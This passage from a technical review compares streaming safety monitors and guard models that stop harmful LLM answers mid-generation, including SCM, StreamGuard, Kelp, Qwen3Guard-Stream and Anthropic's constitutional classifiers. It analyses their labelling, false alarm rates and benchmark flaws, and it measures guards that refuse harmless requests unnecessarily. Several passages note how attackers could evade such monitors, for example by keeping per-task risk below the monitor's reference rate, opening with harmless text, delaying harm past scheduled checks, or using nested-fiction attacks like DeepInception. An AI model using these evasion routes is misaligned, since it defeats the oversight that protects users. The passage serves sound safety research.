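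For agents, *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) starts from an e-process, which divides how likely the scores so far are in failed runs by how likely they are in successful ones. Because this ratio has to be estimated, the method bases its threshold on the highest values the ratio reaches in successful calibration runs instead of using Ville's threshold, and adds a margin for the limited number of runs. It needs at least 59 successful runs for 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 5%, and at least 2,995 for a rate of at most 0.1%.

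On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the method flagged 78% of runs that ended in a wrong answer and 31% of successful runs, with false alarms limited to 40% of successful runs. Stopping whenever the original score fell below 0.4 flagged 84% of failing runs and 60% of successful ones. Recalibrating the scores did not reliably keep false alarms within the limit either. Calibration makes each score match the success rate of runs with that score, but it does not limit the share of successful runs whose score falls below the threshold at some point. Even with the method's lower false alarm rate, a product could hardly interrupt 31% of its successful runs.

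Schirmer and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that their single threshold generally raised the alarm earlier. In one mathematics test, the version of E-valuator that uses Ville's threshold exceeded its permitted false alarm rate, both when that rate was set at 5% and when it was set at 10%.

Both methods assume that calibration data and future outputs come from the same distribution. A new group of users can invalidate the guarantee on false alarms, and a new kind of attack can invalidate a guarantee on misses. Even if the assumption holds, the false alarm guarantee is an average over all harmless outputs. A check could keep the overall false alarm rate within 1% while stopping 40% of harmless chemistry answers, if those answers made up 2% of harmless outputs and false alarms elsewhere were rare enough.

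*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) calculates an upper limit on the risk that remains after a system checks each claim and regenerates those it flags. The risk is measured with the guard model, so a harmful answer that the guard model classifies as safe counts as safe. The proof that the procedure leaves the mix of acceptable answers unchanged assumes that an answer containing an unsafe claim remains unsafe whatever follows, which excludes cases where the model corrects itself.

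*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks an agent over a series of tasks. The monitor limits false alarms as long as the probability of an unsafe event on each task, given everything before it, stays below a reference rate. The tasks don't have to be independent. An attacker who keeps the probability below that rate is therefore unlikely to trigger the alarm.

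### When harm is rare

When only one answer in 1,000 is harmful, most of the stops made by even an accurate check can be wrong. Suppose a check has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5% over the whole answer. Among 100,000 answers, it would make 95 correct stops and about 500 wrong ones, a precision of about 16%. For half of its stops to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

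Stopping every flagged answer can be justified even if only 16% of them are harmful, provided that missing a harmful answer is much more than five times as bad as wrongly stopping a harmless one. But 16% is an average that includes the clearest cases. The threshold should depend on the answers that barely trigger the alarm, which are less likely to be harmful.

A second check can help a great deal. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent, it would leave about 90 correct stops and two or three wrong ones. Anthropic's system runs the probe, which needs little computation, on every exchange and a larger classifier only on those the probe flags. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but interrupts nobody, so the probe can have a low threshold. In a month-long trial on real traffic, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe passed about 5.5%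 of exchanges to the second stage and that the whole system flagged 0.05%. On attempted attacks, the scores of the probe and the larger classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, so adding the probe is more useful than adding a second classifier of the same kind.

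## Scoring a language model's answer token by token

Stopping rules use a detector's scores, which for an unfinished answer depend heavily on how the detector's developers labelled the training data. Most safety datasets record only whether a complete answer is harmful. Developers of streaming moderation therefore have to decide what a detector should learn about, say, token 40 of an answer that turns harmful at token 300.

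### Why classifiers for complete answers misjudge prefixes

A classifier for complete answers typically bases its verdict on its internal state at the last token, which in training is always the end of an answer. When an operator runs the same classifier on a stream, it has to judge answers that break off mid-sentence, which its training never included. For example, an answer that describes a danger before warning against it may look harmful until the warning arrives.

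This mismatch helps explain why such classifiers wrongly stopped answers when Li, Sheng and colleagues ran them after every token. The researchers measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers (here and below, out of 100). For the version with 7 billion parameters, it fell from 92.75 on complete answers to 78.60 on prefixes, even though they picked the best-performing threshold and required ten flagged tokens before a stop. The classifier caught 98.4% of harmful answers when it read prefixes, compared with 92.3% when it read complete answers, so the drop came entirely from false alarms.

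*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in ready-made guards. Its test set includes the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The version of Qwen3Guard for complete answers wrongly flagged 45% of the harmless outputs at some point, while the version for streaming wrongly flagged 13%.

Repeated checks can also take a lot of computation. A classifier that reads text in both directions has to process the whole prefix again at every check. If it checks a 1,000-token answer at every token, it processes about 500,000 tokens instead of 1,000. A classifier built like a language model, which reads only from left to right, can store its earlier results and process just the newest token.

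### Labels for harmful words

Li, Sheng and colleagues trained their own detector, the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM), on labels for individual words. They collected 43,628 answers from an existing dataset and from a version of Llama 3.1 8B without safety restrictions. They used votes from three moderation services to decide whether the newly generated answers were harmful. A language model then labelled each sentence, and the researchers kept only the answers whose sentence labels agreed with the label for the whole answer. Finally, they tagged every word's part of speech and labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful, but not words such as "the" and "with". The resulting dataset is FineHarm, mentioned earlier, which has some 29,000 answers. About a third of the words in its harmful answers are labelled harmful.

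The grammatical rule is crude, but it beat two more elaborate labelling methods in a preliminary test. One compared how likely each word was under a model with safety training and under a model without it, and labelled the words with a large gap. The other had GPT-4o-mini delete as few words as possible to make the answer harmless, and labelled the deleted words. A small SCM reached a macro F1 of 97.91 when trained on the grammatical rule's labels, compared with 89.92 for the first method and 92.76 for the second.

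During training, SCM scores both the individual tokens and the complete answer. Its loss, the quantity that training minimises, has three parts:

L = α × L_token + (1 − α) × L_answer + β × L_logic

The first part penalises wrong scores for tokens and the second penalises wrong scores for complete answers. The third penalises a contradiction between the two. If a is the score for the complete answer and m is the highest score of any token, then

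L_logic = −log(1 − a + a × m)

If a is 0.9 but m is only 0.1, the penalty is 1.66. If m rises to 0.9, the penalty drops to 0.09. When a is 0.1 and m is 0.9, the penalty is just 0.01, so it works in one direction only. The term pushes SCM to flag at least one token in every harmful answer, and the other two terms have to prevent false alarms. Consistent with this, removing the term from the largest version lowered recall from 97.2% to 92.4% and raised the share of harmless answers that passed from 97.7% to 99.3%.

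After training, the developers discard the part that scores complete answers. The largest SCM reached a macro F1 of 97.45 on prefixes, compared with 92.75 for the complete-answer classifier of the same size. But that classifier was unusually weak. A version with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 98.19 on complete answers.

The same filter was applied to the training and test answers, and it removed borderline cases in which the sentence labels and the overall label disagree. SCM may therefore do worse on ordinary traffic. It is also a separate model with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, which the operator has to run alongside the model that writes the answers.

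### Labels for the point where harm begins

Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, learns to recognise the point where an answer becomes unsafe. According to Kavumba and colleagues, every token before that point in its training data is labelled "safe", and every token from that point on is labelled "unsafe" or "controversial". The detector is a language model with a small added component that classifies each token as it arrives. It comes in versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

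The middle label, "controversial", is for content that some products would allow and others would not. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* explains how the Qwen team found such content for the version that judges complete text. The team split the training data in half and trained a strict and a lenient classifier on each half by varying the mix of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair then labeled the other half, and the team marked an example as controversial if the two classifiers disagreed. An operator can run the guard in strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe.

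The choice of mode can matter more than the choice of guard. On Aegis, a collection of requests, the largest complete-text version scores an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, it scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The report's headline average of 90.0 for requests uses the better mode for each benchmark, which an operator cannot determine for unlabeled traffic.

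Streaming lowers accuracy somewhat. Across six collections of answers, the 8-billion-parameter version for complete text averages an F1 of 83.6 in strict mode, and the streaming version of the same size averages 80.4. The 4-billion-parameter streaming version averages 81.0, so using the larger model does not close the gap.

Boundary labels take considerable resources to produce, and they are hard to reuse for other models because they mark positions in one tokeniser's division of the text. Kavumba and colleagues add that the boundary depends on the procedure used to find it, which involves sampling continuations and having a model judge them. The boundary is therefore partly a prediction, even though it looks like a fact about the text.

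### Averages over sampled continuations

Kavumba and colleagues train StreamGuard to make the prediction explicitly. Four models each write four continuations of a prefix. Two are versions of Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and two are versions of Qwen2.5, with 7 and 72 billion. A judge model scores the 16 complete answers, and StreamGuard learns to predict the average score. At the last token of a training answer, it learns the label of the actual answer instead.

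An answer with 100 labelled prefixes therefore requires 1,600 continuations, and the averages are still rough. If a prefix has a true risk of 50% and the judge only answers yes or no, an average over 16 independent continuations has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. The researchers save computation by sampling continuations only for harmful requests and by labelling prefixes less often later in long answers. StreamGuard did about as well when they labelled even fewer prefixes.

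Training StreamGuard on the worst of the 16 scores instead of their average raised the share of harmful answers it stopped on time from 92.6% to 95.1%, but it also raised the false positive rate on harmless answers from 4.5% to 6.8%. With the best of the 16 scores, on-time stops fell to 82.5% and false positives to 4.1%.

Once trained, StreamGuard needs no sampling. It produces one score per token, as Qwen3Guard-Stream does. The guards the researchers timed took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. The slowest took almost as long as an 8-billion-parameter model takes to write a token, but less than a tenth as long as a 70-billion-parameter model takes.

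In the test with 813 harmful answers, StreamGuard stopped 92.6% on time and missed 4.9%, while the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode stopped 89.9% on time and missed 7.9%. Their false positive rates on harmless answers were nearly identical, at about 4.6%. StreamGuard did better on this test, but the test is a poor measure of forecasting because the harmful sentence comes first in 91% of the harmful answers, which leaves a detector little to forecast.

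Kavumba and colleagues scored the continuations with Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode, so StreamGuard learned partly from a guard in the same model family as the baseline it was compared with. Because the Qwen team also published the 813 test answers, some of StreamGuard's advantage may come from a closer fit to the Qwen team's idea of harm.

The two detectors also started from different language models. The closest match to Qwen3Guard-Stream is a small StreamGuard built on Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters. It stopped 92.3% on time, compared with 88.3% for the Qwen3Guard-Stream of that size, with false positive rates of 7.2% and 7.1%. The starting model is therefore less likely to explain the improvement. The training data still differed, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from forecasting.

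### The model's own activations

A detector that uses the generating model's activations avoids most of the computation of running a separate guard model. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attaches a component with 20 million parameters to Qwen3-8B and other open models. The component keeps a running memory of the evidence. At each token, one learned gate controls how much new evidence enters the memory, and another controls how much of the old memory to use.

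Kelp needs labels only for complete answers. Its loss treats the first ten tokens of every answer as harmless, which discourages alarms there, though only 1.25% of the answers that the researchers examined contained harmful content that early. The last ten tokens get the label of the whole answer. In between, the loss penalises sudden jumps in the score and is meant to penalise falls. This encourages a score that stays low until harm appears and remains high afterwards. Such a score can record harm so far but can't forecast it accurately, because an accurate forecast has to fall when the model changes course and refuses to answer.

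The choice of training loss strongly affected how well the memory component could stop answers early on WildGuard prompts. When the researchers trained it on the final token alone, it reached an F1 of 84.3 on complete answers, but only 50.9 when a single flagged token was enough to stop an answer. With the full loss, the two scores were 84.6 and 83.3. On S-Eval, another set of prompts, training on the final token alone caused no such drop, probably because over half of the test answers were harmful, compared with about one in six for WildGuard, so false alarms had less effect on F1.

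Kelp takes little computation. After a 1,000-token prompt, Qwen3-8B took 22.68 seconds to write 1,024 tokens without Kelp and 23.10 seconds with it, an increase of 1.9%. In a test that replaced flagged answers with a refusal, the share of harmful answers fell from 16.5% to 2.0%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, dropped from 7.74 to 7.66 out of 10.

The main comparison in *Kelp* is with large guards that had not been trained on the same data. In a fairer test in the appendix, Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, was trained on that data. It then scored 88.8 on streamed WildGuard answers, ahead of Kelp's 83.3, but Kelp stayed ahead on S-Eval, 92.4 to 79.3.

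To use Kelp, an operator needs access to the model's internals and must retrain Kelp for each new model. Answers from a related model can partly replace the new model's own in training. For Qwen3-8B, Kelp did almost as well when trained on answers from Qwen3-14B as on Qwen3-8B's own, but noticeably worse when trained on answers from Llama 3.1 8B.

*Stop Early, Spend Less* (2026) reports that an even simpler probe, on a single middle layer, reproduces most of the decisions of a strong guard model and takes less than a millisecond per token. Agreeing with a guard is a weaker result than being accurate, because a probe that copies the guard perfectly also copies its mistakes. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor for harm that is implied but not stated in a dialogue. It checks whether the activations have moved away from the path they usually follow in safe answers to the same kind of prompt. It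 had a higher AUROC than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream in both of the paper's main comparisons.

*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the activations of a guard model. It assumes that even if a guard gives its verdict only on a complete answer, its activations must reflect signs of harm before the answer ends. To find those signs, it uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into a small number of active features drawn from a very large set. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts.

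The method records the highest value that each feature reaches in each example and compares safe with unsafe examples. A feature's score is

s = (mean in unsafe examples − mean in safe examples) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

If a feature peaks at 3.0 on average in unsafe examples and 0.5 in safe ones, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.0, its score is 1. The researchers keep the highest-scoring features, about 32 in total. At each token, they multiply each feature's activity by its score, add up the results and stop the answer if the total exceeds a threshold.

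Fang and colleagues call the method training-free. It needs no token labels and can use published autoencoders, but for their experiments they trained an autoencoder on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model for complete text. That guard has to process every token of the answer, so the method lacks Kelp's main saving.

### Checks at punctuation marks

A detector can also wait for a meaningful unit of text. SentGuard, a guard with 4 billion parameters, runs at every comma, full stop, question mark or exclamation mark in the answer, with no exception for abbreviations, decimal numbers or computer code. Yu and colleagues call the resulting chunks sentences, but the chunks average only about ten tokens, so a 160-token answer needs about 16 checks.

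While SentGuard checks one chunk, the generating model writes the next, and the user sees only chunks that have passed. At 80 tokens a second, a chunk takes about 125 milliseconds to write and 36 to check, so each check finishes before the next chunk is written, and only the last check adds a delay. Pausing the model for every check would add 576 milliseconds. The researchers calculated these delays by replaying finished answers, so they could be longer on a busy server.

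The training data contain complete answers and prefixes, with extra prefixes around the first chunk that shows evidence of harm. Yu and colleagues also trained a version on complete answers alone. It flagged 61.3% of harmful WildGuard answers within the first two chunks, compared with 88.7% for the version trained on both. They give no false positive rate for the version without prefixes, so it is unclear whether training on prefixes also made SentGuard more prone to false alarms.

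On average across five benchmarks, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful answers within two chunks and wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless ones. The largest Qwen3Guard-Stream averaged 69.6% and 9.3%. SentGuard's false positive rate varied widely and reached 15.2% on Safe-RLHF, a collection of answers with safety labels. The two-chunk limit runs from the start of the answer, not from where the harm begins, so a guard gets credit for an early flag even if the text so far contains nothing harmful.

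### Different scores for the same guards

Published F1 scores for the same guard on the same benchmark can differ by more than 40 points. The table gives Safe-RLHF scores for three guards that judge complete answers.

| Guard | Qwen's published figures | Fang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 45.2 | 44.1 | 88.7 |
| WildGuard 7B | 64.2 | 62.9 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 70.5 (strict) | 63.2 | 93.2 |

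Gaps this large probably mean that the researchers used different parts of the dataset, different labels or a different share of harmful answers. If someone takes Qwen3Guard's score from one paper and a rival's from another, either model could look better, depending on which papers they choose.

Safe-RLHF also accounts for NExT-Guard's lead on answers. Fang and colleagues report an average F1 of 84.3 for NExT-Guard across three benchmarks, 7.3 points above the best competing streaming guard, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream. On Safe-RLHF, NExT-Guard scores 88.8 and Qwen3Guard-Stream scores 63.7. Qwen3Guard-Stream leads by an average of 1.6 points on the other two benchmarks.

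The comparison on requests has a different weakness. NExT-Guard averages 90.8 on three sets of requests, while the guard it reads, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard for complete text, averages 84.4. The Qwen figures are close to those the Qwen team published for loose mode. The team's published strict-mode scores on the same three sets average 92.3, higher than NExT-Guard's.

Kelp's developers report F1 scores of 86.3 on Aegis 2.0 and 86.1 on BeaverTails, two further collections of answers, but Fang and colleagues report 81.5 and 84.1 for Kelp. They also describe Kelp as depending on token labels, although it uses labels only for complete answers. *Kelp* describes SCM as requiring four harmful tokens in a row, but SCM counts flagged tokens anywhere in the answer. Kelp's developers could not fully reproduce SCM, so they trained Kelp on FineHarm and used SCM's published result. When one flagged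 token was enough to stop an answer, Kelp's macro F1 was 97.57, 0.12 points above SCM's.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind. A language model generates training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, the "constitution", and the company trains one classifier for requests and another for answers. The answer classifier scores the answer at every token and can stop it partway. The system's training includes partial outputs, as Kavumba and colleagues note, although Li, Sheng and colleagues group it with guards that typically need complete ones.

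In that training, each prefix takes the label of the finished answer. With enough data, the resulting scores estimate a similar quantity to StreamGuard's averages. If 30% of the training answers that begin in a certain way turn out harmful, the score that minimises the usual loss for that beginning is 0.3. But long prefixes rarely recur, so each one usually has only one outcome behind it instead of the 16 in StreamGuard. The scores also depend on how common harmful answers are in the training data.

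In a test with 10,000 machine-generated attack prompts, the classifiers reduced the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

For the 2026 successor, Cunningham and colleagues developed a classifier that reads the request and the answer together, because some attacks produce answers that look harmless on their own. They also added the probe that screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The probe's loss does not count all tokens equally:

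L = Σ w_t × ℓ(p_t, y), where w_t = e^(z_t) / Σ e^(z_s)

Here z_t is the probe's smoothed score at token t, p_t is that score converted to a probability, y is the label of the whole exchange and ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong probability. The sum in the denominator runs over all tokens s. A token that scores 4 counts about 55 times as much as one that scores 0. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore score the innocent opening low with little penalty, as long as it scores some later part high. In a harmless exchange, most of the penalty comes from the highest-scoring tokens, the ones that would cause a false alarm.

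The complete system uses about one fortieth of the computation needed to run the combined classifier on every exchange. Because the baseline is that classifier rather than the 2025 system, dividing the earlier 23.7% by 40 would not give the new overhead. Passing only 5.5% of exchanges to the stronger classifier, as in the trial on real traffic, would alone reduce that classifier's work about 18-fold. The rest of the saving presumably comes from using a smaller classifier at the second stage.

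The new system flagged 0.05% of that traffic, about an eighth of the earlier rise in refusals. The two figures come from different samples, and the 0.05% includes all flagged exchanges, while the earlier figure includes only additional refusals.

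## How early harmful text can be recognised

Streaming detectors often flag a harmful answer within its first fifth. How early that is depends on where the harm begins and how much the request had already revealed. Published tests differ on both points, so their results can seem contradictory.

### Early in the answer, but not before the harm

Li, Sheng and colleagues' detector, SCM, stopped harmful answers from FineHarm after 18% of their tokens on average. About half of the stops came within the first 10% of the answer, and over 80% within the first 30%. In samples from Kelp's developers, however, a language model found a harmful word among the first ten in only 1.25% of cases. If harm so rarely appears at the start of an answer, SCM seems to be predicting harm before it appears.

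Much of the conflict disappears when both results use the same unit. The harmful answers in FineHarm average about 416 words, so ten words are 2.4% of an answer and the first 10% is about 42 words. A harmful word at position 30 is therefore in the first tenth of the answer but not in the first ten words. The two teams also define harmful words differently. Kelp's developers looked for the first word that is itself harmful, whereas FineHarm's grammatical rule also labels harmless words in harmful sentences as harmful, such as "guide" in "Here is a guide to stealing cars".

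SCM's timing doesn't require prediction, because a detector that recognised harm a sentence or two after it began could stop answers about as early. In FineHarm's harmful answers, 46% of the sentences are labelled harmful, and harmful words occur about equally often at the beginning, middle and end. The average harmful answer has 21 sentences. If the harmful ones fell at random, at least one of the first three sentences, which make up the first 14% of the text, would be harmful in 84% of answers. Real harmful sentences probably cluster, so harm may start later than this in many answers.

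### What the request reveals

Another possible explanation is that the detector gets most of its information from the request, which SCM receives along with the answer. In FineHarm, 12,677 of the 12,837 harmful answers follow a harmful request. A rule based only on the request, flagging every harmful one, would therefore catch 98.8% of harmful answers before the first token, but it would also flag 6,091 of the 16,245 harmless answers. It would classify about 78.5% of the pairs correctly, with a macro F1 of about 78.

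The largest SCM has a macro F1 of 97.45 and passes 97.7% of harmless answers, compared with 62.5% for the rule. The request can explain why SCM finds so many harmful answers so soon, but not why it raises so few false alarms. To avoid false alarms, SCM has to recognise harmless answers to harmful requests. These answers average 163 words, far fewer than the harmful ones, and many are probably refusals, which tend to be obvious from the first few words.

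Before filtering, 5,726 of the dataset's 14,064 harmful answers came from a version of Llama without safety restrictions. That model supplied none of the harmless answers. Its writing style may therefore be a further clue that helps a detector do well on this dataset but would not help with answers from another model.

The test that Kavumba and colleagues used to time StreamGuard has a similar weakness, because the harmful sentence comes first in 91% of its answers. A rule that stopped every answer after its first sentence would never miss a harmful answer and would be on time in at least 91% of cases, about as often as StreamGuard and the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream. Unlike the rule, both detectors let most harmless answers through, but Kavumba and colleagues measured that on separate answers, so the timing figures alone don't show whether a detector forecasts harm well or just stops everything.

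The 91% is compatible with Kelp's 1.25%. Kavumba and colleagues chose the end of the sentence as the deadline because harmful sentences usually begin with neutral words. A first sentence can easily go past ten words before becoming harmful.

### From none of the answer to all of it

A more direct approach is to vary how much of the answer a classifier sees. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave 6,000 requests to each of seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Dropping a few unclear cases left 41,944 pairs of requests and answers. An AI judge labelled 3.66% of the answers harmful. On a sample of 1,050 pairs, the judge agreed with one human annotator 95.4% of the time and with another 92.6% of the time.

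In this collection, a request's original label is a poor guide to whether the answer is harmful. The request and answer labels agree in only 50.46% of pairs, because most requests labelled malicious received a harmless answer. This is partly because about 84% of the malicious requests come from datasets of prompt injections, which are attempts to override a model's instructions and need not ask for anything harmful.

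The researchers trained five classifiers on requests with complete answers, then tested them with 0% to 100% of the answer visible, in steps of 10%. They measured AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.036 because about 3.6% of the answers in the test are harmful.

| Classifier | Request only | Request and complete answer | First score as a share of the second |
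|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 65% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 71% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 6% |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 55% |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 72% |

With 30% of the answer visible, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their scores on complete answers. Llama Guard scored about 0.78, so nearly all of its performance came from the first third of the answer. The other four reached 55% to 72% of their final scores from the request alone and gained most of the rest in the first tenth of the answer.

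The scores for requests alone are probably too low because the classifiers' training examples always included an answer. Llama Guard's score of 0.052 is barely better than guessing, even though the same requests contained information that the other classifiers could use. Mishra and colleagues did not train a classifier on requests alone. Doing so might raise the request-only scores and reduce the improvement attributable to the early answer.

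Measuring the visible text as a percentage of the full answer also creates two problems. A live system cannot run a check at 30% because the answer's final length isn't known yet. If harmful answers tend to be longer, as they do in FineHarm, their first 30% tends to be longer too, so a classifier could use the length of the prefix as a clue to harm. Cutting every answer after a fixed number of tokens, such as 50, would avoid both problems.

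Mishra and colleagues scored each partial answer separately and did not run a monitor that stops at the first alarm. Their results therefore show how well classifiers rank partial answers, but not how many harmless answers a monitor would interrupt or how much harmful text users would see.

### A prediction from the first token

The earliest prediction is in *ForeSight*, where Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to predict whether an answer will be harmful from the model's activations when it has written a single token. They tested their detector on answers by Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to requests from five safety benchmarks, and counted an answer as harmful or harmless only if three AI judges agreed.

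The first token contains some information about whether an answer will be harmful. On Llama's answers to HarmEval, a collection of harmful requests, ForeSight was right 79.1% of the time, while always predicting "harmless" would be right for about 63% of the answers on which the judges agreed. But on CatQA, another collection, ForeSight was right 64.6% of the time, only slightly better than the roughly 63% from always predicting "harmful".

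Some of the best scores depend on very few cases. Qwen3-8B gave only nine answers to HarmEval that all three judges labelled harmful. ForeSight's reported F1 of 83.06 and accuracy of 98.94% match a test of 94 answers in which the detector caught the only harmful one and raised one false alarm. On such a test, one more mistake would have changed the F1 substantially.

ForeSight also did worse on benchmarks it wasn't trained on. When the researchers trained it on one benchmark and tested it on the other four, its average F1 was between 42 and 59 for Llama and between 59 and 72 for Qwen. When they trained and tested it on the same benchmark, F1 was between 64 and 79 for Llama and between 72 and 83 for Qwen.

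The activations reflect both the request and the first token, so it is unclear how much of the signal comes from each. The detector did worse on activations from just before the first token, which Wang, Wei and colleagues interpret as a sign that the token adds information. However, they trained the detector only on the later activations, which puts the version that sees only the request at a disadvantage, as with the classifiers of Mishra and colleagues.

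The comparison with guards that read text is also hard to interpret. The paper describes these guards as receiving the request and the first ten tokens of the answer, but the guards' instructions in its appendix state that they will receive only the beginning of the answer. If the guards did not receive the request, ForeSight had information they lacked.

A first token can be informative because safety-trained models often begin refusals recognisably. The critical window for refusing may therefore lie at the start. ForeSight's mistakes fit this explanation. It raised false alarms when a model gave a safe or evasive answer to a sensitive request, and it missed harmful answers that came with disclaimers or followed a role-play request. Requiring the judges to agree removed many difficult cases, including about a quarter of Llama's answers.

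### Alarms that come before the harm

To tell whether an alarm is early, one has to know where the harm starts. Fang and colleagues selected 300 answers in which this point was easy to locate, and human annotators marked the harmful tokens. The researchers then compared the position of the first marked token with where each of three detectors raised its alarm.

The alarms from SCM and the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream were concentrated earlier in the answers than the harm was. The alarms from NExT-Guard, Fang and colleagues' own detector, closely matched where people had marked the harm. Fang and colleagues conclude that the other two detectors react to keywords and stop answers too early.

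The reported results include only the overall distributions of alarms and human-marked onsets of harm, not the share of alarms that came too soon. The distributions can still give a minimum for that share. If 60% of the alarms but only 35% of the onsets fell in the first tenth of the answers, at least 25% of the answers must have had an alarm before the harm began. The true share could be much higher. Matching distributions don't show that the detector is accurate on individual answers, because it could be too early on half of them and too late on the other half and still match the human marks overall.

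An onset detector makes a mistake if it raises an alarm before the harmful text begins, but a forecaster such as StreamGuard is meant to do so. All 300 answers in this test become harmful, so stopping them early did no damage. The damage would come from stopping harmless answers that begin the same way, and the test included none.

### Fiction, quotation and late turns

Some harmless answers contain sentences that look harmful out of context. A history lesson may quote propaganda, a novel may include a murderer's threats, and a health article may repeat a dangerous myth before correcting it. SCM's test probably contains few such answers, because the filter used to build FineHarm dropped any harmless answer with a sentence labelled harmful. That cut the number of harmless answers from 29,564 to 16,245, though some of the dropped answers may only have had a sentence labelled harmful by mistake.

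Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, measured this problem on four collections of requests that sound dangerous but are harmless. Their example is a guard that stops at the word "overdose" in a text about preventing overdoses. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and GPT-5 judged whether the system had refused unnecessarily. The smallest Qwen3Guard had an average rate of unnecessary refusals of 26.2% when it read only the request, and 17.1% when it read the request and the complete answer. Its streaming version, which monitored the answer as it appeared, did no better than reading only the request, at 28.4%. The largest streaming version had a rate of 11.4%.

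FreoStream adds a second check to the smallest streaming guard. When the guard flags a token, another component summarises how the text will probably continue, reasons about the whole and classifies it as safe or unsafe. The system stops the answer only if both classify it as unsafe. Adding the second check lowered unnecessary refusals from 28.7% to 7.2%, while the share of successful attacks hardly changed, rising from 12.0% to 12.5%.

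Fiction can also disguise a harmful request. DeepInception, one of the attacks in the same study, wraps the request in nested fictional scenes. It succeeded 28.3% of the time against the smallest Qwen3Guard when the guard read the request and the complete answer, but 16.9% against the streaming version. The streaming version also refused more harmless requests, so it may have stopped more attacks because it was more sensitive, not because fiction is easier to judge halfway through.

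If an answer repeats a harmful claim and then rebuts it, the detector's score should rise at the claim and fall at the rebuttal. StreamGuard's training allows this, while Kelp's discourages it. But being able to lower the score doesn't help if the detector has already stopped the answer. A reader who sees only "Some people believe that drinking bleach cures infections" is worse off than one who also sees the correction.

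The opposite case is an answer that begins responsibly and becomes harmful later. Li, Sheng and colleagues give the example of an answer that calls poaching illegal and damaging, then continues with "However" and offers a step-by-step guide to it. SCM attends to such turning points, but "however" also introduces many harmless sentences. In an example by Kelp's developers, Kelp's score stays between 0.24 and 0.48 while Qwen3-8B states that an exercise is hypothetical and defensive. The score rises from 0.53 to 0.80 as the answer outlines an experiment on a system's weaknesses, and exceeds 0.9 once it describes how to find vulnerabilities and reach customer data. A threshold of 0.5 would trigger the alarm before the most dangerous part, but one example cannot show how often a similar opening leads to a harmless lesson on computer security.

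Mishra and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows how a monitor works could have the model begin with harmless text or hold back the harmful part until after a scheduled check.

### Long answers and visible reasoning

The percentages from these tests do not apply to much longer outputs. Eighteen percent of a typical harmful answer in FineHarm is about 75 words, but 18% of a 5,000-token report is 900 tokens, or 18 seconds of text at 50 tokens a second. If the only harm is a single paragraph near the end, a detector could stop the report at 18% only by predicting that paragraph from an introduction that may contain no sign of it.

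Visible reasoning also makes detection harder, because a model may restate a dangerous request and consider how to carry it out before refusing. A detector may then flag an output whose final answer is harmless. Yu and colleagues included such reasoning in their tests, but their false positive rates cover whole outputs, so these rates don't show whether the reasoning caused the false alarms. The reasoning itself may also be harmful, so an operator who displays it has to judge it as part of the answer. If it is hidden, the operator can wait until the model has decided whether to refuse.

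### Designing a fair test

A fair test would compare harmful and harmless answers to the same request, so that no detector could succeed by reading the request alone. The collection by Mishra and colleagues nearly allows this. Of its 6,000 requests, 509 drew a harmful answer from at least one of the seven models and 18 drew one from all seven, which leaves 491 with both kinds of answer. However, some models give harmful answers more often than others, so a detector might learn to recognise the model instead of the harm. Sampling many answers from one model would avoid this. A separate classifier trained only on requests would show how well an operator could have predicted harm before generation began.

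To test a detector, people would need to mark where the harm starts in each harmful answer, and the results would have to show how many tokens before or after that point the alarm came. Answers that turn harmful in the first sentence should be reported separately, because they leave almost nothing to predict. The harmless answers should include fiction, quotations, corrected myths and refusals, and the detector should run on all answers with the same threshold and stopping rule. A useful result might be that the detector stops 40% of harmful answers at least 20 tokens before the harm begins and interrupts 1% of harmless answers to the same requests.

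## What happens to an answer after an alarm

The reader sees only the system's response to an alarm. The text may stop, disappear, arrive late or continue in another model's words. We can compare these responses using the earlier example of a 1,000-token answer, written at 50 tokens a second, that turns harmful at token 300.

### Ending the answer

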